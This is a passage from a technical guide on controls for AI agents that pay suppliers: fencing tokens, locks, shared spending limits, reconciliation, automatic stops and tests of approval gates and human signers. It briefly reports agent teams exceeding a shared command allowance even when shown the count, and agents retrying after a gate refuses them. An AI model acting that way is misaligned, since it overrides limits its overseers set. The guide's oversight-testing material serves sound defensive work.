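Suppose A sends the payment at second 9, just before it freezes. The gateway accepts token 33 because it is the highest so far, and the bank pays. A never records the result. B takes over at second 31, finds the invoice still marked unpaid, and sends its own payment with token 34. The gateway accepts that too, because 34 is higher than 33.

The total paid to the supplier depends on when A's request arrives:

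| A's payment reaches the gateway | Lock only | Lock and token checks | Shared idempotency key |
|---|---|---|---|
| At second 9, before B's | $500,000 | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| At second 50, because A froze | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| At second 40, because the network delayed it | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |

In the first row, neither the lock nor the token prevents the second payment. A shared idempotency key does, as long as the bank recognises it and B continues A's approved payment instead of making a new proposal. A gateway that marks each approval as used also stops B, provided B is continuing A's approved payment.

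A similar gap exists between the gateway and the bank. The gateway might accept token 33 and then freeze before contacting the bank. If a second copy of the gateway handles token 34 in the meantime, the first will still send its payment when it resumes. To close this gap, the gateway has to pass the key on to the bank.

Although the last column is the best one, a company still needs tokens, because a key only identifies repeats of one action, while a token check blocks everything an outdated copy tries to do. Suppose A froze just before updating a supplier's record, and B has since saved the supplier's new address. If A resumes, its update would restore the old address. A key wouldn't catch this, because A's update is not a repeat of B's, but the token check would block it.

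### The dispute over Redis locks

In February 2016 Kleppmann criticised Redlock, a lock algorithm for Redis. Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and Redlock, defended it the next day on his blog, antirez (2016). The dispute is still useful to anyone choosing a lock, because it was about the same frozen-copy problem and whether real targets can check tokens.

Redlock is designed to avoid relying on a single Redis server. A program tries to store the same random value, with an expiry time, on five independent servers. It holds the lock if at least three of them store the value quickly enough.

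Kleppmann objected that Redlock produces a random value instead of a rising number, so a target can't use it to determine which of two holders got the lock later. He also objected that Redlock relies on clocks being accurate and delays being short enough. In his example, copy A gets the lock from servers 1, 2 and 3. The clock on server 3 then jumps forward, so the lock there expires early. Copy B gets the lock from servers 3, 4 and 5, and both copies have a majority.

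Sanfilippo replied that administrators can avoid such jumps by not changing clocks by hand and by making the time software spread its corrections over a longer period. He conceded that Redis should switch to a monotonic clock, which measures elapsed time and never jumps, and said he would make the change. In his view, Redlock needs only servers that can measure a few seconds to within a modest error, such as 10%.

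In another of Kleppmann's examples, a copy freezes while the servers' answers are on their way to it. It wakes after the lock has expired, reads the answers and wrongly concludes that it has the lock. Sanfilippo correctly replied that Redlock prevents this by checking the time before and after it asks the servers, and giving up the lock if too much time has passed. He accepted that a copy can still freeze after the second check, as A does in the timeline, but said that every lock with an expiry has this problem.

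That is true, so switching from Redlock to ZooKeeper doesn't protect the payment by itself. But it also supports Kleppmann's case for tokens, which ZooKeeper can supply and Redlock can't.

Kleppmann and Sanfilippo disagreed most about whether tokens are practical. Kleppmann thought checking them was "not particularly hard, once you know the trick". Sanfilippo objected that people often need a lock because they have no other control over the target, which might be an outside company's service or a machine that moves physical objects. He argued that if the target can refuse outdated requests, a weak lock that only avoids wasted work is probably enough.

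He also proposed a way to use Redlock's random value. A copy writes its value into the shared record when it starts, and saves its changes only if the value is still there. For a payment, the invoice record would show which copy had claimed it. This works if each copy claims the invoice before reading its status. A copy that read "unpaid", froze, and claimed the invoice after resuming would replace the newer claim and pay again. A rising number in place of the random value would identify it as the older copy.

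Kleppmann has the better argument for targets that the company controls, including its own gateway. Sanfilippo is right about targets that it does not control, which probably include most banks. Whichever lock the company uses, it needs those banks to recognise idempotency keys.

Kleppmann recommended a single Redis server for efficiency locks. For correctness, he recommended a consensus system such as ZooKeeper, or at least a database with reliable transactions, with tokens on every access. After reading the reply, he granted that it made some good points but kept his conclusions. *The Redlock Algorithm*, a later guide on Sanfilippo's website, similarly recommends a consensus-based system or a target that checks tokens when two simultaneous lock holders would cause catastrophic damage. The company should follow that advice for the $250,000 payment.

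### What Kubernetes promises

Many companies will run their agents on Kubernetes and may expect it to prevent duplicates. Three of its features look suitable, but each has a documented exception in which duplicates can still occur.

| Feature | What it offers | Where duplicates remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| StatefulSet | At most one running copy with a given identity in a cluster | Someone force-deletes a copy that is still alive |
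| CronJob set to "Forbid" | No new run while the last one is unfinished | Another CronJob starts the same work, or the scheduler creates two runs |
| Leader election | One copy leads while the others stand by | An old leader keeps acting after a new one takes over |

In Kubernetes, a StatefulSet manages a fixed number of copies of a program, called Pods, and gives each its own identity. A company that wants only one agent has to set the number to one, because a StatefulSet only prevents two Pods from sharing an identity. If the machine running a Pod becomes unreachable, Kubernetes does not automatically delete the Pod or start a replacement, so the agent may stay offline until the machine returns or somebody confirms that the machine is no longer running.

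An engineer can end the wait by force-deleting the Pod. According to Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods*, the system then frees the Pod's identity without confirming that the Pod has stopped, so a replacement can start while the old one is still running. By using the command, the engineer is in effect promising that the old Pod will never contact the others again. Before using it, the engineer should switch off the old machine, or at least block its access to the gateway.

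The guarantee also applies only within one cluster, a group of machines run by the same Kubernetes installation. A company with a standby cluster at another site could have one agent running in each.

A CronJob starts a job on a schedule. Its default setting, "Allow", lets runs overlap. "Forbid" skips a new run if the last one hasn't finished, and "Replace" stops the old run and starts a new one. "Replace" is a bad choice for payments, because it can stop a job that has sent a payment but not yet recorded the result.

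These settings apply only to runs of the same CronJob. If two people create supplier-payment CronJobs with different names, both can run at the same time, even if each is set to "Forbid".

Kubernetes' *CronJob* page also describes scheduling as approximate. The system may create two jobs for one scheduled time, or none, so the page advises developers to make jobs safe to repeat. Since version 1.32, Kubernetes has attached the scheduled time to each job it creates. The agent can use that time to name the run, as Google's scheduler does, so that the name is already taken if a second job is created for the same time.

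If the company suspends its payment job during a fraud investigation and has set no deadline for late starts, Kubernetes schedules the missed jobs immediately when somebody lifts the suspension. Under "Allow", those jobs could run at the same time.

Several copies of a program can use a Kubernetes lease to elect a leader. The leader keeps renewing the lease, and another copy takes over if the lease goes unchanged for its full length. Materialize's *LeaderElection*, the documentation for a program that follows the same procedure, explains that each copy times this on its own clock, so the clocks don't need to be set to the same time. The lease prevents copies from acting at the same time only if they all respect it.

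Kubernetes' election software "does not guarantee that only one client is acting as a leader", according to its documentation, *leaderelection* (2024). The source code of a later release, Kubernetes' *leaderelection.go*, contains the same warning. The failure follows the earlier timeline, with A as the old leader and B as the new one. Kubernetes still describes leases in general terms as ensuring that only one instance of a component runs at a time.

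Kubernetes' *Coordinated Leader Election* describes a newer feature that is still in beta and off by default in version 1.36. It selects which version of Kubernetes' own components should lead during an upgrade, so it addresses a different problem.

All three features make duplicates less common. They leave the gateway to refuse the ones that remain.

### What the lock should cover

One lock could cover the whole agent, one bank account or one invoice.

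Locking the whole agent is the simplest option, but one stuck task then holds up all the others. The lock also doesn't restrict other software. If a refund agent uses the same bank account but has its own lock, both agents can act on the account at once.

A lock on each invoice allows much more work in parallel. Ten copies can pay ten different invoices at once, and a copy has to wait only if another is already paying the same invoice. But the ten copies can together spend more than the account holds, because each accounts only for its own payment, so they also need a shared spending limit.

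For large payments, a lock on the account is usually the best starting point. If the agent makes 160 payments a day and each takes 30 seconds, the lock is in use for only 80 minutes a day. An agent that made 5,000 such payments a day would need almost 42 hours of lock time a day, so it would have to use narrower locks.

Experience at Google also supports using broad locks. Burrows designed Chubby, Google's lock service, for locks that programs hold for hours or days, because locks held for seconds put more load on the service and leave many programs waiting when it fails. He sketched a separate server for short locks, but Google's developers had not needed it.

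The lock should be named after the thing it protects. If one person's job requests a lock called "pay-suppliers" and another's requests "supplier-payments", both will get their locks. One job will have to wait if both request a lock named after the bank account.

### How long the lease should last

A short lease lets a replacement start soon after a crash. With a 30-second lease that the holder renews every ten seconds, the replacement waits 25 seconds on average. A long lease makes it less likely that another copy will take over while the holder is only paused. If a copy freezes for more than 30 seconds ten times a year and for more than five minutes once a year, such a takeover could happen about ten times a year with a 30-second lease, but only about once with a five-minute lease.

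Published lease lengths tend to be short because they come from systems where long waits are a problem. Gray and Cheriton found that a ten-second lease cut the messages needed to keep files consistent by 90%. Total server traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. Chubby's default lease was 12 seconds and could rise to about 60 under heavy load.

A delay of a few minutes rarely matters for supplier payments, so a lease of several minutes makes sense. It should at least be longer than one complete payment attempt. If the gateway waits 30 seconds for the bank to reply, a 30-second lease can expire during an ordinary timeout, even if no instance has frozen.

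Developers often put lock renewals in a separate part of the program, so that a slow payment doesn't interrupt them. But if the payment work hangs and the renewals continue, the stuck copy keeps the lock forever. Renewal should stop when the work has made no progress for a set time.

A longer lease only makes overlaps rarer. The company still needs the token check for the freeze that lasts longer than the lease.

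### When the lock service is down

If the lock service stops responding, the agent should stop any action that would do damage if it happened twice, such as a payment, a deletion or a public announcement. It can carry on reading invoices and preparing drafts without a lock.

Stopping during a lock service outage does little harm if the outage is short. Burrows counted 61 outages in 700 days of operation, totalled across all the Chubby installations in the sample, or about one every 11 or 12 days per installation. Of these, 52 lasted less than 30 seconds. The other nine, about one every 78 days, came from network maintenance, suspected network faults, software errors and overload. These figures are from Google in 2006, and another company's lock service may do much worse. But few suppliers would notice a payment that arrived half a minute late, while two copies that both carried on without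 a lock could pay $250,000 twice.

A copy that already has a lease can finish its current payment while enough usable time remains, and should then wait. This is safe only if the lock service keeps a record of its leases through a restart. Gray and Cheriton suggest that a recovering server without a detailed record wait for the longest lease it had granted to run out.

An instance that has to stop should pause rather than restart, because a restart can make a short outage much longer. When a Chubby client loses contact with the service and its lease runs out, it holds the program's requests for another 45 seconds by default in case the service returns. Burrows reports that many developers instead made their programs crash whenever Chubby changed its master server. At each change, one system of several hundred machines began a recovery that took tens of minutes.

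If a job can't wait out a long outage, such as a payroll due that afternoon, a person should decide whether to run it without the lock. Before starting the job, that person has to cut every other copy's access to the gateway, including copies that seem dead. They should also ask the bank which salaries have already gone out, since the copy that held the lock may have paid half the staff before the outage.

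## Limiting total exposure across many actions

A company can lose far more than it meant to risk even if every payment has the signatures it needs, each goes out only once, and only one copy of the agent is running. This is because each of these controls applies to a single action or a single copy, and none of them tracks the total across payments.

### Three ways to reach a dangerous total

The simplest way around a per-action approval threshold is to take many small actions. If payments under $25,000 run without a signature, an agent can send 40 payments of $24,000 in a day and spend $960,000 without any signer seeing a request. This could happen because a fraudster splits a large invoice or because the agent misreads a price list.

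Several agents can also exceed a limit that they share. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave teams of three agents a task with a joint allowance of 20 commands. One agent planned, one ran the commands and one checked the results. The teams exceeded the allowance in all five runs, typically by a factor of about three, although each command had a sensible purpose. When Heng showed the agents the live count, they still exceeded the allowance in four runs out of five. When the software around the agents kept the count and refused the 21st command, every run stopped at 20.

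Five runs are too few to tell whether showing the count helped. But the last result hardly depends on the number of runs, because software that rejects the 21st command cannot let a team run 21. A company should therefore put a shared limit in the gateway, since writing it into each agent's instructions is much weaker, even with an up-to-date total.

The third way involves approvals that are each reasonable but unsafe together. He and Yu describe a service that runs on three servers and needs two. One agent has approval to drain the first server (take it out of service), and another has approval to drain the second. Each approval was reasonable because all three servers were working when the signers looked. If both drains go ahead, one server is left and the service fails.

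Single-use permissions don't prevent this, because each agent uses its own permission once. A lock would make the agents take turns, but the second drain would still go ahead unless something rechecked the number of working servers. The company needs to treat the one spare server as a shared limit, so that the first drain takes the spare and the second has to wait until the first server is back. The system that carries out the drain also has to check the number of working servers in the same step as the change, since a server could crash after the approval. He and Yu present this as a requirement for future versions of KedgeFlow and have not built or tested it.

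### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its software kept trading on orders it had already filled. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. Its order router, SMARS, received each customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount.

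In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier part of the program and did not test Power Peg again.

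Knight installed the new code in stages starting on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the reused switch turned on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders without counting the shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but this information never reached the router.

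In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades, or roughly 19,000 per order, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. Its final loss was about $10 million per minute of trading.

Knight had a chance to prevent it. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, its systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which turned on Power Peg on those servers too.

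Knight needed a running total of the shares traded for each customer, and a rule that stopped the router when the total reached the amount ordered. A singleton execution lock, which keeps two servers from working on the same order at once, would not have helped because a single faulty server could produce all the repeats. Idempotency keys would not have been an easy answer either, because a parent order normally leads to many child orders, and an exchange has no reason to treat the next one as a repeat.

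Knight also needed a running total of its exposure across the whole firm. The unwanted trades piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop new orders. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened, sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. If the positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced $2 million limit would have stopped the router almost immediately.

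The SEC points out that a simple double-check of the installation could have found the missed server, which is a good argument for requiring a second signer on software changes. But the running totals would have limited the loss whatever the fault was.

For the supplier payments, the gateway should keep the same two totals: the amount paid on each invoice and the amount paid overall. It should update and check them just before it contacts the bank. Knight had several checks on orders before they reached the router, but the fault was in the router.

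### Reserving money before sending it

A running total can fail when several agents use it at once. Suppose the company caps payments at $1,000,000 a day and has already paid $700,000. Three agents each read that figure, calculate that another $200,000 would bring the total to $900,000, and send a payment. Together, the three payments bring the day's total to $1,300,000.

To keep concurrent actions from together exceeding a shared limit, the gateway sets aside each action's amount before sending it. This reservation stays in place until the outcome is known. For a $200,000 action under a $1,000,000 limit, the database adds $200,000 to the total only if the result is no more than $1,000,000. It checks and adds in one indivisible step, so no other request can read the old total in between.

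| Request | Agents check the total themselves | Gateway reserves first |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A, $200,000 | Reads $700,000 and sends; total $900,000 | Total would be $900,000, so it passes |
| Agent B, $200,000 | Reads $700,000 and sends; total $1,100,000 | Total would be $1,100,000, so the gateway refuses |
| Agent C, $200,000 | Reads $700,000 and sends; total $1,300,000 | Total would be $1,100,000, so the gateway refuses |

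*Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, distinguishes a preliminary check from a reservation. The check rejects requests that cannot fit within the limit, but only a reservation sets aside part of that limit, so a request that passes the check is not guaranteed room.

Locking the whole bank account would also prevent the overspending, but each agent would have to wait while another finished its payment. A reservation takes a fraction of a second to make, and the payments can then run at the same time.

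When the bank confirms a payment, the gateway records the reserved money as spent. When the bank confirms that a payment has failed and cannot take effect later, the gateway releases the reservation. If the outcome is unknown, the gateway must keep the reservation. Suppose agent A's payment times out and the gateway releases its $200,000 after ten minutes. The total falls back to $700,000, so agent B's payment passes. If the bank then processes A's delayed payment, the company has paid $1,100,000.

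*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) sets a rule that reserved money can never become available again just because time has passed. *Agent libOS* likewise charges the maximum amount when an outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists.

Keeping these reservations in place can hold up other payments. If five payments of $20,000 time out in one morning, $100,000 of the day's cap is unavailable until someone finds out from the bank whether they went through. If the company can't wait, a signer should raise the cap for the day. This allows the same spending as releasing the reservations, but someone openly accepts the extra risk, and the record of the doubtful payments stays intact. Unresolved reservations should also carry over at midnight, since yesterday's delayed payment could still leave the account today.

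### When small payments need a signature

The daily cap is a hard limit. The company can also set a lower cumulative threshold, which requires a signature once the running total of payments reaches it, even if each payment is small enough to go out without one.

A second copy of the agent that normally pays 200 invoices of $50 a day without approval might start by accident. With a $15,000 threshold for unsigned payments, the gateway would stop after the 300th payment and ask a signer. She should see the day's total and a list of payments sorted by supplier, which would make the duplicates easy to spot. If nothing is wrong, she can approve another block of, say, $5,000. Asking her to approve only the 301st payment would be pointless, because the 302nd would need a signature too.

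A total for each supplier catches large payments that have been split into smaller ones. For example, a fraudster could split $250,000 into 11 payments, each below $25,000. If the company requires a signature once unsigned payments to one bank account pass $25,000 in a week, the second payment that week goes to a signer. A fraudster with many accounts could get around this, so the company also needs the overall threshold.

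A $1,000,000 daily cap that resets at midnight lets an agent pay $1,000,000 at 23:55 and another $1,000,000 at 00:05. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, avoids this with rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals, which include amounts reserved but not yet paid. Requests that no policy allows go to a person.

That design keeps a total for each agent, so a company with three agents on one bank account needs another total for the account. It also approves a request if any one of the agent's policies allows it, so a company that adds a generous emergency policy may loosen the limit on ordinary payments without noticing, unless it applies the overall cap to every request.

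### What stockbrokers must do

American stockbrokers with direct access to an exchange have had to set limits of this kind since 2011. The market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls designed to reject any order that would push the total for a customer, or for the broker itself, over a preset limit. The controls must also be designed to reject orders of an unreasonable price or size, and orders that appear to be duplicates.

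The rule doesn't cover supplier payments, but the arguments over its wording are directly relevant to them. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to count orders when they enter them, because a fast system can build up exposure before any trade is confirmed. The same reasoning supports reservations. One commenter had wanted brokers to count only completed trades, which would have let orders go out until the trades had already broken the limit. Knight's limits for some of its trading groups ignored outstanding orders.

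The SEC made one concession for trading strategies that complete only a small share of their orders. A broker may count those orders at less than their full value if a tested model supports it. That reasoning doesn't apply to supplier payments, because nearly every instruction a company sends to its bank results in a payment.

The regulator also allows a broker to split a customer's limit among exchanges, so a customer with a $1,000,000 limit and access to five exchanges could have $200,000 at each. The broker may not raise the share at one exchange when another share is unused, because each exchange's check has to work as if the customer has spent everything elsewhere. Splitting is easy to build because the checks don't have to share data, but it wastes part of the limit. If the company divided its remaining $300,000 equally among the three agents, each would have $100,000 and none could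 make its $200,000 payment, whereas a shared pool would allow one of them to make it.

Software that splits a budget can also have bugs. *Concordat* (2026), a programming tool for agents, deducts an agent's share from its parent's budget when the parent hands over work. An early version let a parent increase its own budget by assigning a negative share. The next version fixed this. A payment gateway could have the same flaw if it let an agent enter a refund or credit note that made room under the cap.

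The rule leaves the size of the limits to each broker. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff advise brokers to be ready to show why they chose a figure and how it meaningfully limits their exposure. A cap of $50 million would do little to limit the exposure of a company whose agent normally pays $700,000 a day. In its *Market Access Rule* guidance, FINRA, the brokers' own regulatory body, still lists unreasonable limits among the failings it finds.

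Knight was already subject to this rule when it lost the money. Its compliance staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they met the rule, but they had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) later announced a $12 million settlement in its first case under the rule.

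### Comparing the gateway's record with the bank's

The gateway's totals are only as good as its own record. If the bank pays an instruction twice, or an old script pays a supplier without going through the gateway, the total will be too low. Reconciliation finds these errors by comparing the company's record with an independent one, here the bank's list of payments. Each kind of mismatch needs a different response:

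| Gateway's record | Bank's record | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome unknown | One payment | Count the reservation as spent |
| Outcome unknown | No payment | Keep the reservation until the bank confirms that none can follow |
| One payment | Two payments | Stop the agent and start recovering the money |
| Nothing | One payment | Stop all payments and find the other route to the bank |

The comparison should use the payment's unique reference, because matching by amount could settle the wrong reservation if two suppliers are each owed $20,000. Software by He and Yu applies a strict version of this rule. It marks an unknown outcome as completed only when several identifiers of the original attempt match, and it does not accept the expected result alone as proof.

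A payment that matched on Monday may no longer match on Thursday, because the bank can return it if the supplier has closed the account. One of Heng's experiments tested a similar problem in simulated telephone support by undoing changes that agents had already completed, without telling them. Agents with checks only at the time of each action scored 0.07 out of 1. Agents with software that detected the reversal and notified them scored 1.00, because they made the change again. For a returned payment, the agent should only report the problem, since sending the money again needs a new approval.

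Frequent comparisons with the bank's list of payments limit the damage from a fault. If an agent is supposed to pay $100,000 an hour but a fault makes it send every payment twice, a comparison at the end of an eight-hour day reveals $800,000 of duplicates. An hourly comparison reveals the fault after the first $100,000 of duplicates, provided that the bank's list is up to date.

### Getting the money back

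Reconciliation finds a duplicate payment only after the money has been sent. On 25 December 2021, Santander's British bank repeated about 75,000 payments worth £130 million (about $175 million). Harty (2021) reports in *Santander accidentally sent people $175 million on Christmas Day* that the recipients were people and companies that worked for or with 2,000 of the bank's business customers. The bank blamed a scheduling fault. The extra money came from the bank's own reserves, so those businesses lost nothing.

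The average duplicate was only about £1,700, too small to need a signature under most of the schemes described earlier, but the total was double what the customers had ordered. A limit tied to the value of their instructions could have stopped the second set.

Many of the recipients had accounts at other banks, including Barclays, HSBC and NatWest. Santander had to work through those banks and contact recipients directly. Santander UK's *Quarterly Management Statement* reports that the bank had "largely" recovered the payments, with "non-material amounts outstanding". Neville (2022) reported this in *Santander profits soar but fraud remains a problem* on 2 February, 39 days after the mistake.

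That is a good result, but the recovery took time and was incomplete. The bank didn't publish how much was still missing, and a sum that is immaterial to a bank with a yearly profit of £1.86 billion could ruin a smaller company. Even 1% of £130 million would be £1.3 million. Santander also had established contacts at the other banks, and most recipients were presumably honest. A company whose agent has paid a fraudster twice would probably recover much less.

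### Stopping automatically

The gateway should therefore stop payments automatically when the totals are abnormal, without waiting for someone to find the cause. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, but no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Its staff looked for the fault while the router was still trading.

For the supplier payments, sensible triggers include a payment in the bank's record that the gateway never sent, an invoice paid beyond its full amount, and more payments in ten minutes than the agent normally makes in an hour. A warning at perhaps 80% of the daily cap gives a person time to review the payments before the gateway refuses any. The SEC suggests that brokers consider such warnings.

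The stop has to work without the agent's cooperation. The gateway refuses new requests and gives up its bank credentials, so a faulty part of the gateway cannot keep paying. The stop does not recall payment instructions already sent. If ten payments of $20,000 are on their way to the bank, another $200,000 may still leave the account, so the gateway must keep that amount reserved through the stop and any restart.

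A signer who did not start the payments should approve the restart, after comparing the gateway's record with the bank's. False alarms will happen, especially at month-end, when the agent has more invoices to pay. An hour's delay to supplier payments does very little harm, and the company can adjust the triggers afterwards, but it should not let the agent adjust them or clear the stop by restarting itself.

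## Testing the controls before and after launch

The company should deliberately trigger every control before relying on it. Most tests can run against the bank's test service. A few should then run on the live system, with $1 payments to an account the company owns, because live systems often have different credentials and settings.

The company should also write down what counts as a pass before the first test. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026), a study of an approval control for agents, advises buyers to agree in advance on the actions covered, the correct decision for each, the failures they will tolerate and the person responsible for undoing the launch. A single unexplained bypass or wrongly allowed action should stop the launch until someone finds the cause. The tests should also include many legitimate requests, because a gateway that blocked every payment would pass any test that only checks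 for refusals.

A test should continue after the first refusal, because the agent may try again. *agent-risk* (2026) tested two approval gates that let an agent continue after being refused. A gate passed only if the results showed with 95% confidence that at most 25% of runs ended in harm and at least 37% completed the task. One gate failed, but would have passed if the testers had treated each refusal as final. Testers should check what finally reaches the bank.

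### Testing the signatures

| Test | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change one field after both signers approve. Repeat for every field, including a single digit of the account number | The gateway refuses, and the new version needs two new signatures | The changed payment reaches the bank, or the old signatures carry over |
| Use one approval from eight processes at once, then again the next day | One payment | A second instruction reaches the bank |
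| Let an approval expire. Repeat with one signature before the deadline and one after | The gateway refuses, and the signers have to review a new request | The payment goes out, or silence counts as approval |
| Have one person sign twice, on two devices | The request still waits for a second person | The gateway counts two approvals |
| Remove a signer from the list after she signs but before the payment | The gateway refuses and asks for another signer | Her approval still counts |
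| Contact the bank from the agent's machine without using the gateway | The bank refuses the login | The bank accepts the login, even if no money moves |

Wang recommends running the last test with the agent's actual credentials, because a restricted test account doesn't show what the agent can reach. The engineer should also try every other route that might hold a login, then switch off the gateway to see whether any payment still goes out. Some companies first run a gateway that only records what it would have refused. This can reveal a forgotten route, but it doesn't show that the gateway can block anything.

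Wang's study is the closest published test of this kind. In his design, a service signs a single-use pass for one exact action, and a gate checks the pass before releasing the action. The gate rejected altered contents, an expired pass and a bad signature. When eight processes presented the same pass at once, it let only one through. But Wang was testing his own design, ran each fault case once, and had software issue the approvals. The study shows that such tests are practical, but it doesn't measure how often the gate would fail in real use.

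The tests can be faulty too. To find out, the company can switch off one check at a time on the test system and confirm that the matching test now fails. Wang did something similar with 1,360 requests that the gate should refuse. With the complete rules, the gate refused all of them. It let 140 through when it didn't compare the action with its approval, and 240 when it didn't check whether the approval was still current. If every test still passes with the expiry check switched off, the tests never reached that check.

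### Testing the execution controls

| Test | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Let the bank pay, then drop its reply | The gateway records an unknown outcome, keeps the money reserved, and can retry without paying again | Two payments, or a record that the payment failed |
| Hold back the request until after the gateway has retried, then release it | One payment | Two payments |
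| Deliver the request twice | One payment, counted once in the daily total | Two payments |
| Start two copies of the agent on the same invoice | One works while the other waits, then finds the invoice paid | Two proposals for one invoice |
| Freeze the copy that holds the lock, let a second copy take over and pay, then wake the first | The gateway refuses the old fencing token | The gateway accepts anything from the first copy |
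| Restart the agent, and then the gateway, between approval and payment | The payment goes out once, or stays open until a person resolves it | A second payment, a repeated email to the supplier, or an approval missing from the record |

The second and third results depend on the bank recognising idempotency keys. If it doesn't, the gateway shouldn't retry in the second test, and the third will probably produce two payments. The company then knows it has to rely on reconciliation for that fault.

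Testers should drop some requests on the way to the bank, as Li did in LIMBO, and some replies on the way back. If they dropped only replies, a gateway that gave up after every timeout would pass all the duplicate tests but leave suppliers unpaid when requests were lost.

Testers need to repeat the restart test at several points, including just after the gateway marks the approval as used and just after it contacts the bank. Wang killed one process after the gate had recorded its decision but before anything was sent. The gate did not accept the pass a second time, and Wang's test program then completed the original action from its saved record. An ordinary restart may not include such a program, so someone has to notice that the payment was never sent.

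The results should come from the bank's list of payments, not from the agent or the gateway. Wang points out that a "not found" reply from his test service meant only that the service had no record of a file, and the file could still exist. In his main experiment, he therefore also downloaded all 4,800 files from storage and compared them with what the gate had approved.

### Planting bad requests

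Planted test requests, which may help keep signers attentive, also measure how many bad requests they catch. The method is well established in other fields. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose the same test for the people at AI companies who review what automated monitors flag. They report that nobody has run such a test on those reviewers, or at least published one. Anthropic's experiment used paid testers, so it doesn't fill this gap.

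A planted request should contain an error that a signer could find in the evidence she is expected to check. An experienced colleague with unlimited time should review each request first, and the company should drop any whose error the colleague can't find. The errors should also vary in difficulty. *EverydayBench* (2026) planted errors in agents' answers to test AI reviewers. Its best reviewer caught 97% of citations swapped for one from a different site, but only 86% of altered values. A simpler reviewer caught 97% and 74%. Signers may differ from software, but a company that plants only invoices from implausible suppliers will probably overestimate how many changed account numbers its signers catch.

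The best reviewer also flagged 14 of 120 answers that nobody had altered. The company should count how many good requests each signer refuses, because otherwise a signer could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

Signers should know that the company plants test requests, but not when. The company should randomly assign each one to a signer and a time of day. Otherwise, a signer who happens to get the hard ones at 5 p.m. will look careless. The company should also record how many requests the signer had already reviewed that day when each test request arrived, so that it can compare her first ten reviews with her later ones. Missing one planted request is weak evidence about a signer and a poor reason to discipline her.

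Planting some errors earlier, before the automatic checks, tests the whole chain. Suppose testers send 100 fake invoices to an agent's inbox. Automatic checks stop 60, and the signers refuse 20 of the remaining 40. The company stops 80% overall, but the signers catch only half of the fakes they see. Pistillo and colleagues recommend measuring the share that gets past both the checks and the signers, which is 20% here.

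### Making sure a planted request cannot take effect

It is safer to send all planted requests through a second gateway that has no bank credentials than to give the live gateway a list of requests to block. If that list were lost, every approved test would become a real payment. The signed record names the second gateway, so the live one will reject the approval if it ever arrives there. The signers' screen should identify both gateways by neutral codes, or the signers will quickly learn which requests are tests. Tests that use fake invoices need a second copy of the agent, connected only to the second gateway.

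As another safeguard, the planted payment should go to an account the company owns. A signer who looks up the account holder will discover the test, but she will also have caught the error. A planted deletion should name a decoy database with no real data. Before the first real test, two people who know about the plan should approve a planted payment and confirm with the bank that no money arrived.

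A signer who refuses a planted request should learn immediately that it was a test. Otherwise she may phone the supplier to complain, or freeze its account. Two people outside the signing team should keep the list of tests, so that nobody can pass off a real fraud as a test.

### Testing an automated reviewer

A company that uses a model to screen requests should check that the model responds to the facts it is supposed to judge. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a test for this that took only 40 calls to the model. The tester copies a real request, removes the relevant fact entirely, and has the model score both versions the same number of times. For a supplier payment, that fact could be a warning that the account number doesn't match the one on file. If the scores are the same with and without the fact, the model isn't using it.

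The second test checks that each setting the reviewer depends on has an effect. In that study, three settings had no effect. In one case, the company's own software silently dropped the required output format before passing the request to the model. Both tests need repeating whenever the model, prompt or request format changes.

### How many tests are enough

A signer whose true catch rate is 90% has a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of catching 29 planted requests in a row. If a signer catches all 29, the company can therefore be 95% confident that her rate is above 90%, assuming the requests are independent and typical. The company needs 46 requests if it wants to allow one miss, and 61 to allow two.

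The organization has to choose the number of bad requests before the test starts. If it plans 29, sees one miss and then adds 17 more to reach 46, a signer who catches 90% of bad requests has a 7.2% chance of passing, not 5%. Even a signer who catches 95% will catch all 29 only 23% of the time, so failing the test doesn't prove that her rate is below 90%.

Most signers will miss several planted requests. If a signer catches 18 of 29, the measured rate is 62%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 44% to 77%. Telling a signer who catches 80% from one who catches 60% takes about 80 planted requests each, or 16 working weeks at one a day. Even one a day would be far too many for a signer who sees only three real requests a day, so the company should combine the results of several signers, although it will then know less about each.

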